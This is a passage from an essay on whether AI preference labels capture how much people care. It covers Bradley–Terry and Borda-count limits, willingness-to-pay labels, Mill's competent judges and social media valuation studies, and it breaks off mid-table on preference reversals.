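The usual reply is that real labels are noisy and the noise is informative. Suppose people pick each stylistic improvement 55% of the time and the correct medical answer 99.9% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model turns these shares into score gaps of 0.2 for each style prompt and 6.9 for the medical one, so A comes out well ahead. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) agree in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the reply works in an ideal case, where one person with fixed values compares the same pairs many times and errs as the model assumes. Her labels would then reveal those values up to a constant.

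Kaufmann and colleagues argue that, in practice, pairwise choices also carry some information about the strength of a preference. A reward model gives similar scores to similar texts, so it can estimate how often people would choose one text over another from their choices between similar pairs. In simulations where the true values were known, the size of the gap between a standard reward model's scores correlated with the size of the true difference. The correlation was clearly above zero in every simulated dataset.

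But the reply assumes that people waver less when more is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers. In one pair, the worse answer has an obvious spelling slip, and in the other, it contains dangerous medical advice. People would reject both almost every time. If they do so 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements a gap of 4.60. Correcting two slips then adds up to 9.2, twice the figure for correcting the medical advice, so B wins again. How often people pick the better answer shows how easily they can tell which one is better. As Xing pointed out, a serious error that few people notice can split their choices almost evenly.

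Even if how often people pick an answer did depend only on the values of the two answers, the developer would have to know how frequency relates to value. Zhao and colleagues consider another version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking an answer is its value divided by the sum of both values. Answers worth 0.8 and 0.4 then get two thirds and one third of the picks, and so do answers worth 0.02 and 0.01, although the first pair differs by 0.4 and the second by 0.01. They prove that the worst-case loss for this version grows in proportion to the number of strategies, provided that some queries can be worth more in total than others. The developer couldn't tell from labels alone whether this version or the usual one was right.

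In practice, most datasets also contain only one label for each pair, which can't show how often people would choose one option over the other. If a reward model were trained on one such pair alone, widening the gap between the two options' scores would always reduce the loss, so the gap would grow without limit. In real training, similar pairs and limits on the network prevent this, so the final gap depends heavily on how the network generalises.

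Developers can collect other evidence of strength. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, ranks comparisons by some sign of strength and trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores in comparisons ranked higher. They tested it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments for each pair. Using agreement among the four workers as the sign of strength raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the workers' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Response times, which Xing proposed using, did not help, perhaps because the workers also had to write justifications and answer other questions. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can tell which answer is better, so the gain from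 agreement is evidence that it helps a model learn this. The benchmark doesn't test whether larger gaps correspond to more important differences.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) makes fuller use of graded labels such as "slightly better" and "clearly better". It fits them with ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories, and its reward models predict the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. A grade is still not an amount, so a labeller could reasonably give the same grade, "clearly better", to both the corrected spelling and the corrected medical advice.

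*GOPO* (2026), by contrast, trains language models only on the ranks of their answers' scores, so it doesn't rely on the sizes of the gaps between them. It modifies GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rescales the scores for each prompt by their average and spread. This rescaling already discards much of the information about gap sizes. Suppose a model's two answers to the medical question score 0 and 100, and its two answers to a style prompt score 0 and 0.2. GRPO converts both pairs to −1 and 1, so it would remove the difference in importance between the prompts even if the reward model had measured it perfectly.

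### Pooled labels and the Borda count

The arguments so far assume that the labels all reflect one set of values. Real datasets combine labels from many people, who were often given different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, her mood, or the question she was answering.

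In their main example, a chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families pay for their studies. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose one student in five is poor and gains 1 from the information, while each of the others loses 0.2 because it takes up space. On average, students gain 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, but only 20% pick the answer that mentions the grant.

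Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda vote, each voter ranks the candidates and gives zero points to the last, one to the next, and so on, and the candidate with the most points wins. For labels, the equivalent score is the share of people who pick an answer over another, averaged across all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

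A Borda count records how many alternatives an answer beats, not by how much. Zhao and colleagues show what can go wrong with three queries that a model can't tell apart, so that it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The queries play the part of voters. With values that fit their example:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
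| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C is not the best on any query, but it is nearly as good as the best on all three. The Borda count still selects A. If C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, the rankings and the points would be the same, and A would be the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that labels penalise careful reasoning because a model that rechecks its steps often wastes the reader's time and only sometimes catches an error. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that rechecked its steps with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model used in place of human labellers, chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This is weak evidence about people, and the shorter of two correct answers may well be better. But the result does show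 how a useful habit could lose most comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the order learned from pooled comparisons matches the order of average values if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this requirement, because the grant's value varies much more from student to student than the value of general advice does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data.

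Their proof assumes that each person always picks the answer she values more at that moment. Gölz and colleagues ask whether the result improves when each person's choices are noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In their model, values run from 0 to 1, and a reliability parameter multiplies the difference between two values before it enters the formula. At a reliability of 5, a person picks the best possible answer over the worst 99.3% of the time. In the grant example, the poor students pick the grant answer 99.3% of the time and the others pick it 26.9% of the time. Its overall share rises from 20% to about 41%, but it still loses.

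The noise helps because the students who lose only a little from the answer sometimes pick it anyway. It doesn't help enough, because once a person almost always picks an answer, caring about it more hardly changes her labels. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one label, then for any method there are cases where the best attainable average value is at least about half the reliability parameter times what the method achieves. At a reliability of 5, that is about 2.5 times. RLHF's worst case is worse, and the factor can grow exponentially with reliability when the penalty for moving away from the starting model matters.

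Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic. Half of its labels record which answer was more helpful, and the other half which was more harmless. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, and marked down answers with a wide range. The best version scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time, and it judged helpfulness correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both. A developer can use a wide range as a sign that the labels conflict, but can't tell from it how much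 is at stake for either side.

Whether strong preferences should count for more is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving a minority with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Labellers could also gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, although a Borda count already gives them an incentive to misreport.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

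Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers for the missing number directly. After picking the better answer, the labeller states her willingness to pay for it, which is the most she would give to get that answer instead of the other. If she states an amount w, training adjusts the scores to reduce

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

A $5 improvement should then have five times the gap of a $1 improvement, even if they are for different prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the best available model if there are enough of these labels to cover every prompt and answer.

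Whitfill and Slocum built a dataset called CardinalPrefs by asking labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one. It has over 25,000 judgments from five labellers, some of them undergraduates and some freelancers. The labellers earned about $15 an hour and reported that naming an amount added 6–10% to the time each comparison took. Some of the values are not in dollars, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting one reference improvement to 1 and asking for the others relative to it. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, the better answer explained some common data structures and the worse one was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal and informative.

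Whitfill and Slocum compared ordinary DPO with a version that learns from the stated amounts:

| Test | Picks only | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model the labeller preferred (401 trials) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Same, in the 48 trials where the methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Ranked held-out pairs as the labellers did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
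| Same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows come from the closest test of the three-prompt problem. Labellers judged two models that differed on exactly three prompts, stated an amount for each difference, and then said which model they preferred overall. The stated amounts identified the preferred model significantly more often than picks alone did. But picks alone were right in 83% of trials, so the theorem's bad case was uncommon here, though it did occur. The test also somewhat favours the amounts, because a labeller who has just stated three amounts may simply add them up when judging the models. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which makes a chance finding more likely.

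The remaining rows come from training a 7-billion-parameter language model on the dataset. The lower accuracy on style fits the method's aim, because labellers would pay little for better style and so the training gives it little weight. The model trained on amounts did better where the labellers had named larger amounts. But both models ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than chance, and both lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten. When Whitfill and Slocum varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the accuracy of the model trained on amounts ranged from 34% to 65%, so a difference of two or three points is not strong evidence. They report no significance tests for these rows.

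Whitfill and Slocum also checked whether the amounts were more than noise. A model trained on them predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on picks, so the amounts evidently follow some pattern that picks miss. Agreement between labellers was modest, at about 67% on a small shared set. The bell-shaped logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry formula describes the random error in a single comparison and implies nothing about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair. Whitfill and Slocum are therefore mistaken when they argue that the model must be wrong because the amounts don't follow that curve.

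The proof that stated amounts identify the best model assumes that a dollar always measures the same amount of value. Economists call this quasi-linear utility. It is a reasonable approximation for one person and a few dollars, if a price measures value at all, but much less reasonable for the medical error. Someone who would pay $1 to fix a spelling mistake can't offer $1,000 to avoid a lethal one if she has only $200 to spare.

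The assumption is also doubtful when comparing labellers, because a dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum handle this by dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. This removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes any real difference in how much the labellers care. If one labeller compared mostly medical answers and another mostly poems, a typical improvement to a medical answer would count as much as a typical improvement to a poem.

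*PRISM-X* (2026) avoids adding up prompts by asking people to value whole models. Each participant talked to four versions of a chatbot, some adapted to that participant's earlier preferences, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Participants then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each version, from $0 to $10. Under the experiment's rules, a participant would buy at a randomly drawn price only if it was no higher than the amount she named, so she gained nothing by misstating the most she would pay. The payments were again hypothetical. A subscription price can reflect everything a person noticed while using the model, but a model that gives lethal advice once in ten thousand conversations would probably get the same price as one that never does.

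## Is a thing worth what people would give up for it?

When Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers what they would pay for the better of two answers, they relied on the old idea that a thing's value to a person is what she would sacrifice for it. If she would give up at most $20 for a concert ticket, the ticket is worth $20 to her. The sacrifice need not be money. Someone who would drive three hours to the concert, but not four, values it at between three and four hours of driving. Sacrifices in the same unit give cardinal information without requiring anyone to measure a person's thoughts or feelings directly.

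Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, needed a measure of this kind because he judged laws by the balance of pleasure over pain they produce. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he described how to add up the pleasures and pains of everyone affected, although he did not expect anyone to do the full calculation before every moral judgment or law. Quinn (2014), in *Bentham on Mensuration*, argues that Bentham was committed to calculating but also knew that a legislator has only indirect access to other people's feelings. Money offers an indirect way to compare them. A person might pay the same amount for a good dinner as for relief from toothache, though the two feel nothing alike. The American economist Wesley Mitchell (1918) was sceptical. In *Bentham's felicific calculus*, he listed the idea that money is a common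 denominator for unlike sensations among the assumptions Bentham needed, and he thought it a delusion that rational calculation governs what people do.

Besides willingness to pay, economists now use willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give a thing up. The two amounts can differ greatly. Suppose a woman has $1,000, values every doubling of her money equally, and values a certain good as much as one doubling. She would pay up to $500 for it, because halving her money would exactly cancel the benefit. If she already owned it, she would want at least $1,000 to part with it. For a good she values as much as having ten times her money, the amounts are $900 and $9,000. She can't pay more than the $1,000 she has, but she can ask for any amount. She might pay all her money for a medicine that would save her life, and refuse any sum to give the medicine up.

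The gap also appears where budgets hardly matter. People who have just received a coffee mug tend to ask more for it than others will pay for one, probably because they mind losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it. A developer who wants to know how much a correct medical answer matters could ask how much a user would pay to get it, or how much the user would have to be paid to accept a wrong one, but has no reason to expect the two amounts to match.

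### Mill's test

John Stuart Mill grew up on Bentham's doctrine and later revised it. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he replies to the complaint that a philosophy of pleasure is fit only for pigs. He argues that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and that we can find out which of two is more desirable by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable. Later writers call these people competent judges.

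Mill then describes a stronger case, in which the judges prefer one pleasure even when it brings more discontent, and "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure" that human beings can enjoy. He concludes that the preferred pleasure is so superior in quality that quantity becomes "of small account". He thinks most people feel this way about their own minds. Few would agree to become an animal in exchange for all the pleasures an animal can have, and no educated person would agree to become ignorant, even if convinced that ignorant people are more satisfied. He allows an exception for people in extreme unhappiness, who might exchange their lives for almost any other, including one they look down on.

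Economists would call this a question about willingness to accept, with pleasures in place of money. Mill did not object to trade-offs in themselves, but he thought only the feelings and judgment of experienced people could show whether a pleasure is "worth purchasing at the cost of a particular pain". In his view, comparing quantities of pleasure and pain, as Bentham proposed, also requires such judges, since only someone who has felt two pains can say which is sharper.

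Mill was defending a moral theory, and applying his argument to economists' surveys or to AI extends it beyond that purpose. The extension has some support from Mill scholars. Saunders (2010), in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, points out that Mill's criterion is not revealed preference. People sometimes choose poetry over pushpin, a children's game, and sometimes the reverse. If choosing a pleasure were enough to make it the higher one, each would be higher than the other.

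### Why people give up the better thing

An obvious objection to Mill is that people who can enjoy the higher pleasures often give them up. Mill accepts that they do but denies that this shows what they value. He says that some choose the nearer good from "infirmity of character", even though they know it is less valuable, just as people damage their health by overindulgence while knowing that health matters more. This happens just as often when both pleasures are bodily, so the weakness is not specific to choices about higher pleasures.

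Many others begin with a youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and become lazy and selfish as they grow older. Mill thinks these people had already become incapable of the higher pleasures before they devoted themselves to the lower ones, so they did not choose the lower over the higher. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies if a person's work and company give her no chance to use it. People then turn to inferior pleasures because these are the only ones they can get or can still enjoy.

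Suppose a woman who used to love novels now watches short videos every evening. She gives up an hour of reading for an hour of video, so judged by what she gives up, the video is worth more to her. She may prefer it, or she may be sorry each night that she didn't read, have lost the concentration that a long book needs, or come home from work too tired for anything else. Her evenings look the same in every case, but an observer could learn more by changing her circumstances. If she reads as soon as the phone is in another room, the cause was probably weakness of will. If she reads again when her shifts are shorter, it was probably tiredness. If she tries reading for a month and slowly begins to enjoy it again, she had probably lost a capacity that she could recover.

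In each of these cases, the choice is flawed evidence. Mill's stronger test raises a difficulty that would remain even if everyone chose calmly and with all their capacities intact. There may be goods that people would not trade for any amount of something else, in which case there is no finite exchange rate to measure.

### Is there always a price?

Scholars disagree about how many such goods Mill believed in. Millgram (2008), in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, reads Mill as holding that competent judges rank pleasures lexically. They put higher pleasures first and consider the amount of a lower pleasure only when choosing between options that offer the same higher pleasure. Millgram reads him this way because Mill held that liberty outweighs any amount of the goods a society could gain by giving it up. Without a lexical ranking, a utilitarian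 might have to approve of a regime that kept its subjects content with drugs and shallow pastimes.

Millgram also explains how such a preference could arise. Mill and his father, James Mill, believed that pleasure spreads between ideas a person associates with each other, and used this to explain misers. A miser associates his five dollars with everything they could buy, such as a cappuccino or a used paperback. The pleasure of all these things collects on the money, until he wants it more than anything it could buy and refuses to spend it. He is making a mistake, because five dollars will buy only one of those things. Justice, in the sense of secure rights, also collects pleasure from everything it makes possible. But protecting one pleasure does not use it up, so a person who refuses to trade it away is making no mistake. A refusal to sell can therefore come from confusion or from good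 sense, and an observer who records only the refusal cannot tell which.

Saunders thinks that quality and quantity usually trade off. Someone who cares only about wine may prefer a glass of excellent wine to a bottle of bad wine, but she will take a bottle of slightly worse wine over a thimbleful of the excellent one. "Higher" is also a comparative, like "taller": chess is higher than draughts, which is higher than pushpin. If every difference in quality outweighed every difference in quantity, someone living the ideal life would give up even poetry whenever they could have more philosophy. Saunders also points out that Mill's passage about refusing any quantity of a lower pleasure begins with "if", so Mill allows that some pleasures may be superior to this degree without claiming that all higher pleasures are.

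An example from the philosopher Roger Crisp poses a problem for Saunders's view. An angel offers you either the life of the composer Haydn, which lasts 77 years, or the life of an oyster, which has only the faintest pleasures but lasts as long as you like. Saunders replies that Haydn's pleasures are better, so it can be rational to choose less of them. But if a year of Haydn's life is worth some fixed number of oyster years, even a billion, a long enough oyster life is still worth more.

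One way out is to suppose that each extra year adds less value than the one before. If the first century as an oyster is worth 1 and each later century is worth half the previous one, the total never reaches 2. A life worth 3 is then better than an oyster's life of any length. Saunders mentions diminishing returns in passing, to explain why even a lifetime of pushpin may give only limited pleasure. Diminishing returns also affect the measure of sacrifice, because a person can refuse to exchange one good for any quantity of another even when both have ordinary, finite values.

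Such a person differs from someone with a truly lexical ranking in the risks she will accept. Suppose a poem is worth 3 to her, an hour of pushpin is worth 1, and further hours add less and less, as before. No number of hours would make her give up the poem. But she would accept a 10% risk of losing it in return for one hour, because the expected loss is only 0.3. Someone who ranked poetry lexically above pushpin would accept no risk at all. Few people seem to live that way. Parents who would refuse any sum for a child's life still drive the child to the cinema. They may not be thinking about the risk, which Mill could call another lapse, but they are at least as likely to be making a sensible trade.

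A lexical ranking also breaks the link between preferences and numbers. Suppose that each option contains some amount of a higher good and some amount of a lower one, and that each amount can be any number between 0 and 1. A single score would have to work as follows:

1. For any fixed amount of the higher good, the option with the most of the lower good needs a higher score than the option with none. The scores for that amount therefore cover an interval.
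2. The intervals for two different amounts of the higher good cannot overlap, because even slightly more of the higher good has to win.
3. Each interval contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, and no two intervals share one.
4. There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there are not enough fractions to go round, and no such score exists.

These preferences are complete and transitive, but a tiny change in the higher good can reverse them, so the proof that a utility function exists does not apply to them.

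The lexical reading still has defenders. Riley (2024), in *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem*, argues that for Mill the feeling of justice is infinitely superior in quality to any pleasure that conflicts with it. Millgram finds the language of infinity anachronistic. He thinks Mill was not looking for a mathematical model, and that any model that produces the right preferences is as good as another.

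Saunders has the better case on Mill's chapter about pleasures, where the basic test requires only a decided preference. Millgram's best evidence comes from the last chapter, where Mill gives justice an absolute character that ordinary benefits lack. Mill may well have given absolute priority to secure rights while allowing trade-offs between pleasures such as poetry and pushpin. What people would give up for a thing is an incomplete measure of its worth if there is even one good they would not trade for any amount of another, so it hardly matters here which pleasures Mill had in mind.

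### Who counts as competent?

Suppose a man knows both opera and darts and chooses darts every time. Mill could say that the man must have lost the capacity to enjoy opera. If the only evidence of this loss is that he chooses darts, the argument is circular, and no one's choice could count against opera's superiority.

Mill's definition of competence avoids this. The judges must know both pleasures and be equally able to enjoy them, and neither condition depends on which they prefer. Somebody could check whether the man still follows an opera with pleasure before asking him to choose. Mill also says that if competent judges differ, the majority decides, which would be pointless if disagreeing made a judge incompetent. Saunders adds that a competent judge who is tired of poetry may turn to pushpin for a while. He compares the judges to a jury, whose verdict is evidence of the truth but does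 not create it, so even a majority could be wrong.

Mill uses the definition to explain away every apparent case of someone preferring a lower pleasure to a higher one. He doubts that anyone equally open to both has ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". He says he believes that people who sink into lower pleasures had already lost the capacity for higher ones, but he gives no independent evidence. He also looks for lost capacity only in people who choose the lower pleasures. A scholar who can no longer enjoy a game of darts fails the condition of equal enjoyment as clearly as the man who can no longer enjoy opera. Mill's claim that Socrates knows both sides of the comparison with a fool is likewise doubtful, since Socrates has never lived as a fool.

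Mill can dismiss misers because they are a small minority of those who have both spent and saved. Millgram sees a deeper problem, which is that the majority's preferences also depend on its surroundings. In a society where liberty always came with electric shocks, people would learn to dislike it. Mill wants to discount their verdict, but he can't do so by saying that liberty is valuable, because he was relying on the preferences of experienced people to establish that. Millgram compares Mill's position to the view that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she knew more. Both start from preferences and then need grounds for calling some of them mistaken.

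The charge of circularity therefore succeeds against Mill's confidence that judges will prefer the higher pleasures, but it does less damage to his method. If an investigator decides in advance what knowledge and capacities a judge needs, tests for them, and then accepts the judges' answers, the result can surprise her. She still has to defend her choice of tests, and she cannot do that by counting more preferences.

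### Paying people to give up social media

Economists have used sacrifice to measure the value of social media. It usually costs its users nothing, so statistics based on prices capture little of what people get from it. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018) estimated the value of popular digital services by asking people to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for money. Some offers were real, which gave participants a reason to choose honestly. If a researcher offers different sums to different people, the share who accept each sum shows how the service's value varies among its users. The sum that half of them accept is the median value.

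Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that digital goods have brought large gains in well-being that gross domestic product misses. They propose supplementing the national accounts by regularly repeating such experiments with a large, representative set of goods. The method is cheap and covers goods that have no price. But it records the sum people would accept to give up a service, and Mill's reply casts doubt on inferring their well-being from that sum.

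*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which some users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the experiment they used Facebook much less than before, and they also valued it less. The sum they would accept to deactivate it again fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*

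Allcott and colleagues infer that the usual measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. On this view, people who had been on Facebook every day for years knew only life with it, and a month away brought them closer to being competent judges. But Mill's argument about lost capacity can also support the opposite conclusion. After a month away, a user may have lost track of her friends' conversations and fallen out of the habit of joining in, so that Facebook has less to offer her than it did. The lower sum would then reflect her lost capacity, and the earlier sum would be the better guide. The reported rise in well-being favours the first explanation, but the fall in the price is consistent with both.

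People who had gone without Facebook for a month felt better for it on average, but they still wanted 86% of the earlier sum to leave again. Either most of the original value was real, or a month was too short for people to stop overvaluing it, or they want things from Facebook other than feeling well, such as keeping up with the news.

### When everyone else stays

The sum a user would accept to give something up can mislead even if she knows exactly what she wants. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked college students about TikTok and Instagram. They first found the smallest payment each student would accept to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on the platform. A random draw set the price, as with the subscriptions in *PRISM-X*, to encourage honest answers. They then asked the students to consider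 a large-scale deactivation in which the other participants would leave too.

The platforms made the students better off by the standard measure, which holds other people's use fixed. When Bursztyn and colleagues included the effects on people who do not use a platform, the result turned negative. They describe a "product market trap", in which active users of a platform would prefer that it did not exist.

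In a made-up example, a student values a world without the platform at $0. Being on it with everyone else is worth −$10 to her, because it takes up her evenings. Being the only one to leave is worth −$50, because her friends make their plans there. She would demand $40 to leave by herself, but she would pay up to $10 for everyone to leave. If 100 students feel the same, the platform's benefits come to $4,000 by the standard measure, although together the students would be $1,000 better off without it.

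The student's demand for $40 accurately reflects what she would lose by leaving the platform on her own, and it doesn't come from weakness or ignorance. The error is to treat the $40 as the value to her of the platform existing. What people would give up for something always depends on the alternative, and her alternative is being left out while others stay. The value of staying also depends on who else is there. According to *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), measuring how much users value their connections on such networks is essential to judging how platforms and their regulation affect people's welfare, but economists had not yet done so.

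The evidence for the trap comes from college students and covers only two platforms, so the finding may not hold for older users or for services that people mostly use alone. Search engines and maps, for instance, probably do little harm to people who don't use them.

### The case for asking about trade-offs

Economists have good reasons to keep asking what people would give up. Time and money are limited, so a city that builds a park instead of a clinic has traded one for the other, whether or not anybody worked out the exchange rate. People who are asked only what is important can call everything important. Asking what they would give up makes them set priorities, and those priorities are their own rather than a philosopher's or an official's.

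*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of this kind, collected over a million choices from 3,358 people about 126 aspects of life. Respondents rated how much of each aspect they had from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those levels, such as more happiness for their family or more honour for their culture and traditions. Starting from the current level matters because the value of a little more depends on how much a person already has. Someone in poor health will usually give up more for a slight improvement in health than someone who is well.

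A point of the respondents' own life satisfaction was worth only about twice as much to them as a point of the average aspect. A point of an aspect related to family, financial security or health was typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, and a point of their children's health was worth 67 times. This is the economists' best argument against replacing prices with questions about happiness. People knowingly give up some happiness for other things, so a fall in reported well-being does not prove that they chose badly. The Facebook users who felt better offline but still wanted a large sum to stay offline may have been making such a trade.

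Benjamin and colleagues also address the worry that nobody in their study actually gave anything up. They cite an experiment in which people overstated the total they would pay when the question was hypothetical, but any overstatement of how much more they would pay for an improvement was not statistically significant. Children's health ranked first and status near the bottom, so respondents may also have wanted to look good. But when the researchers had people rate how socially desirable each aspect sounds, the ratings explained only 15% of the variation in the estimated values.

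Finding a common unit is harder. Whether people value watermelons more than grapes depends on whether one counts by the piece or by the pound. Shoppers can compare a dollar's worth of each, but family happiness has no market price. Benjamin and colleagues used points on the respondents' own scales as the unit, and got broadly the same results when they instead based the unit for each aspect on how widely people differ on it. That is reassuring about the broad ranking, but it doesn't show that a point means the same to everyone.

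The study also could not have detected a good that people would refuse to trade for any amount of another. The changes ranged from one point to eight, so the largest exchange on offer was eight points of one aspect for one point of another. A mother who always chose her children's health over her social status would give the same answers whether a point of health was worth nine points of status to her or more than any number of them. The statistical model can assign only finite values, so it assigns her a large one in either case. Respondents could tick a box to say that a decision made no sense and give a reason, such as that the two aspects go hand in hand. Refusal to trade was not among the listed reasons, though respondents could write in their own.

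### Whose sacrifices train a reward model?

A developer who collects preference labels, or amounts of money like those in Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, has to decide whose judgment counts. A user might ask why the sky is blue and get two correct answers, a pleasant analogy and a harder explanation that takes ten minutes to work through. A labeller who can't follow the explanation understands only one of the answers she is comparing. If she picks the analogy, or says she would pay nothing for the explanation, her label shows what is useful to people like her, but it is poor evidence about which answer is better for a reader who can follow both.

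The company could apply Mill's conditions by testing whether labellers understand both answers before they choose, and giving them time to do so. It should not use their choices to judge their competence. If it dismissed labellers for preferring the analogy and then reported that competent labellers prefer the explanation, it would repeat the mistake in the argument about opera and darts. It also should not ignore everyone who fails the test, because many of the chatbot's users would fail it too, and an answer they can't follow is worth little to them. Mill asked which pleasure is better for someone capable of both, but a developer also has to decide what to do for people who at present are capable of only one.

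Preference labels and amounts of money both leave out the people who never see the answers. Suppose a chatbot writes excellent job applications. Each applicant would pay to keep using it as long as the others do, but all of them might prefer that nobody had it, because polished letters no longer help anyone stand out and everyone has to send more of them. A reward model trained on the applicants' choices would still give the letters high scores, because it rates each letter with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, as the standard measure of social media's value does. This example is hypothetical, but comparing two letters could not reveal whether applicants would prefer that nobody had the chatbot.

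A reward model also puts everything on one scale. This is harmless when people would trade the goods for each other, as they do with wit and brevity. It is a problem if the developer, or the people whose preferences the model is meant to serve, would not trade one good for any amount of another. Suppose a score gives 1,000 points for a safe answer, none for a dangerous one, and up to 999 points for style. A safe answer then always scores higher than a dangerous one. But training raises the average score, so better style can make up for a small risk of danger. An answer that is certain to be safe and gets 500 points for style scores 1,500. An answer with a 1% chance of being dangerous and 520 points for style averages 990 + 520 = 1,510, so training favors it. Raising the reward for safety to a million points would rule out that trade, but 20 extra points for style would still outweigh a 1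 in 100,000 risk of danger.

The developer could instead keep two scores and use style only to break ties in safety. But two answers will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so style would almost never count, and the chatbot would choose an unreadable answer over a clear one that was very slightly riskier. Saunders made the same objection to an ideal life that gives up all poetry for a little more philosophy. A more practical rule is to discard every answer above some level of risk and rank the rest by quality. To choose that level, the developer must still decide how much usefulness to give up for a given gain in safety.

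## Do preference labels record preferences that people already had?

Developers who ask labellers for picks, ratings or prices usually assume that the labellers already had preferences. Survey researchers stopped taking this for granted decades ago. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation between earlier and later answers was low, and many respondents' answers looked random. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it has no opinion. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

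Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference labels contain non-attitudes too. These non-attitudes can't be detected if each person labels a pair only once. Suppose again that 75 of 100 labellers click on the goldfish couplets. Perhaps 50 of the 100 prefer the couplets, while the other 50 don't care and click at random, 25 on each poem. The labels would look the same if all 100 had a preference, with 75 preferring the couplets and 25 the other poem.

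Asking everyone a second time would help show how stable their preferences are. If three quarters of the labellers always prefer the couplets and the rest always prefer the other poem, everyone will give the same answer twice. If half have a firm preference and half click at random, about 75% will repeat their answer. If every labeller wavers, picking the couplets three times in four, about 62.5% will repeat their answer.

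### Preferences formed while answering

People may also form a preference in response to being asked for one, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 261 male undergraduates chose between paired bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair was more likely to win, and the other had a larger prize. Students who chose the bet that was more likely to win often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

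Lichtenstein and Slovic give the details for one student, whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards:

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36 | 35 in 36 |
| Prize | 1,600 points | 400 points |
| Loss otherwise | 150 points | 100 points |
| Average result | about 385 points | about 386 points |
| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |

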